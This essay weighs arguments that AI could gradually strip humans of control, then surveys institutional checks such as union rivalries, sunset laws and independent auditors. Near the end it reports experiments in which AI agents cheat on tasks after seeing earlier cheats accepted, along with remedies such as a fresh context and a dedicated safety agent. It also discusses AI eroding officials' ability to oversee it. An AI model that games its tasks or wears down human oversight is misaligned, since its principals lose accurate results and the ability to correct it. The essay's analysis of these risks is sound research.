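*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes how attention to visible problems could leave prevention underfunded. For example, the news covers floods but not the years when flood defences hold. If AI systems select information by how much attention it attracts, governments will spend more on emergencies and less on the engineers who plan defences. As those engineers leave, officials will rely more on AI, and the remaining experts will get less practice.

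In Sahoo's model, a government's ability to question AI recommendations shrinks by up to 8% a year as it delegates decisions, and by another 9% a year if nobody uses that ability. A government that delegates everything would lose 17% a year and have 16% of its original ability left after a decade. In the simulations, governments pass a point of no return after about 18 years, or about 25 with ordinary safeguards such as a register of challenges to AI decisions.

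These dates are not measurements or reliable forecasts. The equation for human ability leaves out training and hiring, so ability can only fall or stay level. The rates are also poorly supported. One source Sahoo cites for the 9% figure is a 2009 article titled *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory*. The paper is most useful for its account of how neglecting prevention and relying on AI could reinforce each other, a pattern researchers could look for in real agencies.

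### Whether owners and voters would keep control

Tom Davidson, who studies the risks of advanced AI, set out the most detailed criticism in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). He accepts that people may stop earning wages. But if AI systems earn no wages either, all the income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. AI could invest their money as well as anyone else's, and governments could tax the proceeds and share them out. Competition would not obviously lead AI systems to own property themselves, since an owner can let an AI run a business freely and still keep the profit.

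Davidson therefore expects power to concentrate in a few people's hands. He guesses that if developers learn to make AI do what people intend, it is about ten times less likely that everyone loses power. This is a serious objection to the claim that all of humanity would lose control. It is much less reassuring for people who own little, because they would lose their influence in either case.

In the discussion under Davidson's post, Kulveit replied that property and taxes both depend on a state that enforces them. Another reply pointed out that a worker who loses their savings can still earn a living, but someone who lives entirely on dividends or state payments can't. Kulveit also argued that nominal ownership can outlast real control. English kings once decided what customs duties to charge and how to spend the money. Officials still collect the duties in the king's name, but he has almost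 no say over them.

Another commenter objected that the English kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed, and Parliament's allies drove out James II. This history shows that people with a strong legal claim to power can fight for it and lose, but it does not support the idea that owners would let themselves lose control without noticing.

### Whether AI could strengthen human oversight

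Davidson also thinks AI could help people keep control. Truthful AI advisers could warn a president or chief executive where their decisions were leading, and help rival governments reach agreements. He adds that handing decisions to AI could be good if it shared people's aims, since human decision-makers are often selfish or incompetent. On this view, an agency that delegates most of its work is not drifting if it serves its purpose better as a result.

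One reply is that leaders often ignore good advice already. Another concerns whom a government's AI would serve. Kulveit expects it to serve the state as an institution, so that officials end up approving whatever it proposes. If it served the president personally, the country would be moving towards a dictatorship. Davidson asks why officials would not see this coming and change the AI's goals. They might, if they still understood the system well enough to notice the problem and had the authority to act. Shu and Wei argue that cost-cutting gradually removes that understanding, but nobody has measured how fast.

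Kulveit argues that culture shapes what people want, so a society whose culture came mostly from AI might come to welcome the loss of human control. A commenter doubted this, pointing out that the French court read Voltaire, who criticised it, because few writers on its own side were as witty. If AI makes good writing cheap, groups that favour human control could produce work as engaging as their opponents' with a fraction of the money.

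### Whether people would resist in time

Davidson argues that a gradual problem leaves time to respond, because people will understand it better once it begins and will have more capable AI to help them. However, the change may not be gradual everywhere. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) presents an economic model in which firms that mix people and machines gradually reduce their human share as AI improves. Where firms are either all-human or all-machine, the all-human ones can disappear at once when machine production becomes cheaper, so an industry that had seen few job losses could have little warning.

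Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that writers on gradual disempowerment describe feedback that makes it worse but leave out feedback that would slow it. People who expect to lose their jobs, for example, organise. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke machines in 1811–12, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the early 1830s. The people AI displaces today are often skilled professionals, who may organise more effectively than those workers did. Jedlička also thinks the European Union's social protections may help it absorb the shock better than the United States.

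Jedlička concedes that the direct effects of the machine-breaking were often short-lived. Workers gained more from unions and the vote, but a strike threatens employers only while they need the strikers. If AI can do the strikers' work, that threat weakens when workers most need it. Differences between countries help only if a country that keeps people in charge can compete with those that don't.

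Past automation is a further reason for doubt. Over the past two centuries, machines have replaced most farm workers and weavers, while wages rose and the vote spread to nearly all adults. Kulveit and colleagues answer that economies still depended on people after those changes. The historical record fits both views, because no earlier technology removed the general need for human work. But it is evidence against assuming that this time will be different merely because a new machine can do many jobs.

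### Evidence from the United States in late 2026

The most widely reported figure bearing on the argument is workers' share of national income. In the third quarter of 2026, pay and benefits made up 49.6% of US gross domestic income, according to Commerce Department data (Main Street Independent, *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter*, 2026). 2026 is on course to be the only year since 1929 with a share below half. Corporate profits reached a record share of income (International Business Times, *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy*, 2026).

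A separate official measure tracks workers' pay as a share of the value of what businesses produce. It fell to 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. Crosby (2026), in *A new low for American workers*, notes that this was the lowest figure since the series began in 1947, and that the share was 63.9% in early 2000.

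Most of that fall came too early for current AI to have caused it. The decline began in 2001, according to a speech by Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve, described in EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) shows that the share has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010, so at least 7 of the 11 points had been lost by about then. AI may have contributed to the latest drop, but we can't separate it from other causes using these figures alone.

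Even if AI had caused a fall in workers' share of income, that would be weak evidence for the conclusion. Workers can get a smaller share and still earn more. If total income grows by 5% while their share falls from 51% to 50%, their pay rises by about 3%. The share also measures what employers pay for work rather than how much they depend on it. If everyone stopped working, the country would lose far more than half its income, because most machines and buildings would stand idle. And people can lose income without losing their votes or legal rights.

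Tax revenue is a better guide to whether a state still needs its people. In the 2024 financial year, individual income and payroll taxes provided about 84% of US federal revenue, and corporate income tax about 11%. Some individual income tax is paid on investment income, but the US government was still far from the automated state in the example.

Some evidence also fits the early steps of Shu and Wei's model. EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026) reports that a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study of more than 20 companies found employees moving into supervisory roles. But a supervisor who understands the work and can stop it still has a good deal of control.

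Shu and Wei suggest measuring how often people override actions that AI has started. A falling rate could mean that reviewers are paying less attention or that the AI is making fewer mistakes. An agency could tell which by planting known errors among the AI's decisions and counting how many its reviewers catch each year.

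## Ways of holding a system to its purpose

People have tried to keep systems to their purpose by giving their leaders rivals, setting an end date for the system, and having outsiders check on it. Each method addresses some causes of drift but does little about others. For example, an election can remove an official who has grown comfortable, but it won't make a vague goal measurable.

### Rival parties in a printers' union

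The International Typographical Union, a North American printers' union, is the best-known exception to Michels's iron law that a few leaders come to control every organisation. Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman studied it in *Union Democracy* (1956). Two parties, the Progressives and the Independents, competed for its top posts, and the union had remained democratic for half a century. Lipset (1988) later wrote that the union showed the iron law "was not made of iron".

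A rival party ends the officials' monopoly of knowledge that Michels described, because its leaders also understand the business and have a strong reason to tell members what the officials are doing wrong.

Several conditions helped the ITU's parties survive. Printers earned similar wages and often spent their free time together, so they could discuss union politics without going through the officials. Each workplace had a "chapel" whose officers did not owe their positions to the union's administration. Losing an election was also bearable for someone with a good trade to go back to. Strauss's 1991 chapter *Union Democracy* contrasts this with the position of unskilled workers, for whom union office can mean a higher standard of living, and officials in that position fight much harder to keep their jobs.

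It is hard to say which of these conditions mattered most. According to AcaWiki's *Union democracy*, a summary of the book that lists six groups of causes, the researchers had no precise way to estimate how much each contributed. Jorrat's *"Union Democracy", a Limited Replication*, a later study of a printers' union in Córdoba, Argentina, suggests that some of the conditions are not enough on their own. This union had only about 500 members, and its officials kept their ordinary jobs and had no union newspaper to control. Even so, one group had run it for most of its history and rarely faced organised opposition. Unlike the ITU, it had few posts that gave their holders power independent of the leadership. Jorrat did find competing currents within the ruling group, so members may have had more choice than the single list of candidates suggests.

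Party competition like the ITU's is rare. Strauss could find only one other union in the literature with a party system by a strict definition, a 13,000-member branch of an Australian ironworkers' union. The ITU's own competition weakened soon after the book came out, and Progressives controlled its executive council from 1958 to 1978. Meanwhile, computers were replacing typesetters. Strauss reports that mergers of small local branches and a split between the typographers and the lower-status mailers also damaged the union's democracy. The ITU had 121,858 members in 1964 and about 44,000 active ones in 1986, the year it ceased to exist. Most of what remained joined the Communications Workers of America.

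Members of the ITU used their power near the union's end. In 1985 they rejected a merger with the much larger Teamsters union by two to one, although their own union was shrinking, because they feared losing their autonomy. The vote resembles a choice of purpose over survival, but the merger would also have ended the ITU as a separate union.

Critics of union democracy argue that rival factions waste energy a union needs for dealing with employers. Strauss replies that leaders who can lose office are more likely to know what members want, and that members who have a say are readier to make sacrifices in a strike. But elections tie leaders to what current members want, so if those members care less about the founders' purpose than the founders did, a well-run election will help the union abandon it.

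### Sunset laws

A sunset law closes an agency on a set date unless the legislature votes to renew it. Colorado passed the first modern one in 1976. Reviewers usually examine the agency beforehand and recommend closing it, changing it or leaving it alone. Sunset laws are meant for agencies that survive through neglect, because an agency now closes if the legislature does nothing. In Washington State, the underlying laws also lapse a year later, according to JLARC, the legislature's auditors.

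Baugus and Bose (2015), in *Sunset Legislation in the States*, collected the results of 505 reviews in 11 states.

| State | Reviews | Boards or laws ended |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio, 2005–10 | 274 | 79 (29%) |
| Texas, 2006–13 | 79 | 14 (18%) |
| Maryland, 2007–12 | 47 | 3 (6%) |
| Nevada, 2012 | 29 | 3 (10%) |
| Seven other states | 76 | 5 (7%) |
| Total | 505 | 104 (21%) |

Ohio reviews many small boards and temporary committees. Excluding Ohio, the share of reviewed bodies that were closed falls to about 11%. If reviews come every 12 years, that is about 1% a year. US federal agencies, which have no general sunset law, closed at a much higher rate of 3.8% a year in Lewis's data.

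Some closures also move work elsewhere rather than end it. The Texas Sunset Commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews* lists 603 reviews since 1977, with 42 agencies and programmes abolished and another 54 abolished but transferred or merged. In 2025 Texas abolished its Lottery Commission and gave the lottery to the state's licensing department, which a review a few years earlier had found was stretched by decades of taking in new and troubled programmes.

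The threat of closure may matter more than closure itself. Baugus and Bose think sunset laws mainly help legislatures pull agencies back from the governor's preferences. Governors work full time, but only three states have full-time legislators with full-time pay. A legislature can threaten to cut an agency's budget, but the agency is often part of a large department that legislators don't want to damage.

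A sunset law would change the bargaining in the earlier pollution rule example. The agency could move policy from 50 to 60 because the House, which wanted 40, could not reverse the change alone. Under a sunset law, both chambers must vote to renew the agency, so the House can demand a return to 50 in exchange for its vote. However, if closing the agency would reduce strictness to 0, the House would end up 40 points from its ideal, compared with 20 if policy stayed at 60, so the agency may guess that the House is bluffing.

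By this reasoning, sunset laws should work best on bodies that legislators could do without. Texas once let its dental licensing board lapse, after the board failed to reach the compromise legislators wanted with another board. But Texas also reviewed its prison department in 2024–25, and few people would expect a state to close its prisons. The Texas Sunset Commission's *What does "Sunset" mean?* explains that the legislature cannot use the process to abolish some bodies, including river authorities.

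The dental case also shows a limit of sunset laws. They make an agency answer to current legislators, who may want something different from those who founded it. An agency could lose its renewal vote because it kept to its original purpose.

### What the reviews cost and who influences them

A review can take thousands of hours of work. Baugus and Bose cite a Nevada study estimating that Texas spent $28.6 million on reviews over 27 years and saved $783.7 million, or $27 for every dollar spent. The Texas Sunset Commission now puts the return at $17 per dollar. Many of these estimated savings do not come from closing anything. The commission expects its 2025 round to save $135 million over five years after costs. It expects a plan to place prisoners in rehabilitation programmes sooner to save $147 million, more than the entire net saving.

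Broader evidence is less favourable. Research by Jonathan Waller, reported by Baugus and Bose, found that states with sunset laws spent slightly less than others, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. The Center for Effective Government's *Sunset Commissions* (2006) reports that South Carolina ended its programme in 1998 because the reviews cost far more than they brought in. It also describes a 2001 survey in which 32 states said they had tried sunset reviews and 16 of those had dropped them. Baugus and Bose list only five outright repeals by 2010, so the count depends on what qualifies as a repeal.

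Reviews also attract the people with the most to lose. Reviewers interview an agency's board, its staff and the profession it licenses, all of whom tend to want it to continue. When Texas considered deregulating or moving some health licensing programmes in 2014–15, it received about 2,500 public comments, according to the Texas Comptroller. The Texas Public Policy Foundation, which campaigns for smaller government, complains that special interests use the reviews to get their own policies into law.

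Baugus and Bose initially suspected that legislators used the threat of closure to attract donations and favours. They looked for states where party leaders took part in the reviews and the deciding committee was more partisan than the legislature. Only one of the 25 states with enough information met both conditions. This gives little support to their suspicion, though the evidence is indirect because they did not examine donations. The licensed trades do not always win either. In the two legislative sessions before 2025, Texas reviews eliminated 68 kinds of licence and permit, including those for guard dog trainers.

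A sunset date may encourage the behaviour it is supposed to prevent. An agency that must win a vote to survive has a reason to please legislators and avoid unpopular decisions as the date approaches. Investigators could check for this by comparing the agency's inspections or refusals in the year before a review with those in other years.

### Foundations that plan to close

Some charitable foundations set a fixed closing date. Julius Rosenwald, who made his fortune at the retailer Sears, Roebuck, argued in 1929 that perpetual foundations tend to become bureaucratic. He required his own fund to spend all its money within 25 years of his death. It closed in 1948, 16 years after he died, having helped build about 5,000 schools for Black children in the American South.

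A closing date removes one reason for a foundation to hoard money, because the money no longer has to last for ever. Suppose a foundation has $100 million and earns 5% a year after inflation. It can spend $5 million a year indefinitely, or about $8 million a year if it plans to close in 20 years. Staff have to protect a permanent fund, as some university presidents appear to have done, but a closing date requires them to spend it all.

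A closing date can also protect a donor's intentions from later trustees. John M. Olin, an American manufacturer who supported free-market causes, wanted his foundation to spend its money within a generation, while people who shared his views were still running it. It closed in 2005. However, donors who set a closing date may also write clearer instructions or pick more loyal trustees, so comparing their foundations with perpetual ones would not show the effect of the date itself.

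Closing dates suit problems that money can reduce fairly quickly, but they are a poor fit for ongoing work such as keeping an archive or watching for a rare disease. Founders can also change the date. In 2025 the Gates Foundation said it would close at the end of 2045, instead of several decades after its founders' deaths.

### What easy endings destroy

An organisation that might close soon finds it harder to make long-term promises. Suppose a forestry agency needs 40 years to grow a wood, and each review carries a 10% chance of closure. The agency has a 59% chance of surviving those 40 years if it is reviewed every eight years (five reviews), and an 81% chance if it is reviewed every 20 years (two reviews). A landowner who relies on the agency's help would have more reason to plant trees under the 20-year schedule.

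Expertise also suffers, because a specialist has less reason to spend five years learning an agency's work if the agency may not exist in six, and the best staff can most easily leave early. If the legislature later wants the agency back, it can restore the budget in a day, but new staff will need years to learn the work.

Sunset laws also have a political drawback, because they reverse the trade-off Shepsle described. They give officials less freedom, but each renewal lets a new majority reopen the bargain that created the agency. This is useful if officials have drifted, but harmful if the agency exists to keep a promise that later politicians will want to break, such as a central bank's promise of low inflation.

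Legislators can reduce these costs by reviewing an agency without putting its existence in doubt, but officials may then ignore the review. The Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* instead recommends a credible threat of expiry with no automatic extensions. A legislature could reasonably do this for a board that licenses a low-risk trade, but not for one that manages nuclear waste.

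### Auditors who don't work for the firm

Outside evaluation is meant to keep people from judging their own work or paying someone else to judge it favorably. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested how much an auditor's independence matters. The Indian state of Gujarat required polluting factories to hire a private auditor, so an auditor who reported bad news risked losing the client. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but independent measurements showed that 59% did.

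The experiment covered 473 plants. For about half of them, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had other people repeat some of their measurements. In the second year they also paid these auditors for accuracy. The auditors were 80% less likely than those at the remaining plants to report falsely that a plant met the standard. The plants they audited then cut pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation, with the worst polluters making most of the reduction.

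This is strong evidence that what auditors report depends on who pays them, and that honest reports can change what firms do. It doesn't show which of the changes to the auditing mattered most, because the researchers introduced several together. It also helped that the auditors had something definite to measure and that a regulator could punish the factories, advantages that an evaluator of a school's "commitment to excellence" would lack.

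### The right to leave

Users can discipline an organisation by leaving it, provided they have an alternative and the organisation needs them. In 2006 the English health service began letting patients choose between hospitals for planned treatment. Prices were fixed, so hospitals could compete only on quality. Martin Gaynor, Rodrigo Moreno-Serra and Carol Propper found in *Death by Market Power* (2013) that patients became less likely to die in areas where hospitals faced more potential competition, and that the cost of treating them did not rise.

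Some researchers doubt such findings. Allyson Pollock and colleagues criticised a similar study in *The Lancet* in 2011 because it measured quality by deaths from heart attacks. Heart attack patients arrive as emergencies and rarely choose their hospital. Supporters of the research reply that a hospital that improves its management to attract other patients may also treat emergencies better.

Leaving can also make matters worse. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described how Nigeria's state railway lost freight to lorries without improving. The government covered the railway's losses, and the customers most likely to demand better service had been the first to leave. Strauss notes that union members can in principle quit or vote to change unions, but that rules requiring membership and agreements between unions not to poach members limit that freedom.

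### Targets that performance can't lower

A fixed outside target helps prevent floating goals, since people can't lower it after a bad year. But it protects a purpose only if the measure is fixed as well. The US No Child Left Behind Act of 2002 required every pupil to be proficient in reading and mathematics by 2014, but let each state choose its own tests and pass marks. In *Mapping State Proficiency Standards onto NAEP Scales* (2009), the National Center for Education Statistics compared those pass marks with results on a common national test and found that 15 states had lowered at least one standard between 2005 and 2007.

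The target of 100% had stayed the same while the standard for "proficient" had fallen. The national test could reveal this because schools had little to gain by raising their scores on it. The target was also unrealistic. By 2014, the federal government had exempted most states from it, which left schools without the fixed standard the law was meant to provide. A lower target that officials were willing to enforce might have protected the law's purpose better.

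### Remedies for drifting AI agents

Researchers have tested three fairly simple remedies for drift in AI agents. None changes the model's weights, so developers can use them with existing models.

One way to hold a system to its purpose is to restate the goal, either emphatically in the prompt, as in the simulated investment fund, or by copying rules unchanged into each summary, as Chen did. Both methods worked well in those tests, but they hold the agent to a written text, so they help only if the text is right. If the principal changed a rule and the software kept copying the old version, the agent would keep following the outdated rule.

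A fresh context removes the record that the agent has been imitating. In Vaid's experiments, giving a fresh agent notes and having it take over eliminated about four-fifths of the extra cheating that followed an accepted cheat. It did not change how often agents cheated when they had not seen an accepted cheat. If the model is replaced but the full record is kept, the new model can inherit the old one's drift. A fresh agent also lacks any useful knowledge that the notes leave out.

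The most reliable remedy tested for teams was to make one agent responsible for safety and give it authority over the other agents' code. NASA's safety staff were nominally responsible for safety but were not independent enough. The experiments did not test what happens if the safety agent drifts.

### Who guards the guardians

Each of these devices relies on a delegate, such as an auditor, a review commission or a safety agent, that has its own budget or instructions and can also drift. The Texas Sunset Commission was set up to review whether agencies are still needed, and it publishes its own estimate of how much money it saves. Baugus and Bose mention a state senator who had served on it twice and introduced a bill to abolish it because he thought it had outlived its usefulness. The commission's survival does not show that it has drifted, but like the agencies it reviews, it has an interest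 in being found necessary.

Checking an audit can take much less work than doing it, so adding an inspector to watch the auditor need not lead to an endless chain of inspectors. Suppose an auditor falsifies 50 readings and an inspector repeats a random 10% of all readings. The auditor has about a 0.5% chance of escaping notice. A small inspectorate can therefore keep many auditors honest, and a legislature can watch a small inspectorate more easily than a large industry. The calculation fails if the inspector gains from the same false readings, as the supervisors of Soviet factories did.

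Guardians can also watch each other. Each of the ITU's parties gained votes by exposing the other's failures, so they did not have to be more honest than other union officials. This fails when the rivals share an interest, such as higher pay for all officers. The economist Leonid Hurwicz, in his Nobel lecture *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007), thought a chain of guardians might also end with people who enforce the rules out of conviction.

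Members of a union, or voters in a democracy, are the last people who can hold it to its purpose, and most of them are busy. Strauss reports that branches of one Australian metalworkers' union had an average of 2,000 members, of whom an average of six came to meetings. He thinks members can control their leaders without everyone attending, as long as a core of volunteers follows the business closely and anyone can oppose the leadership without suffering serious consequences.
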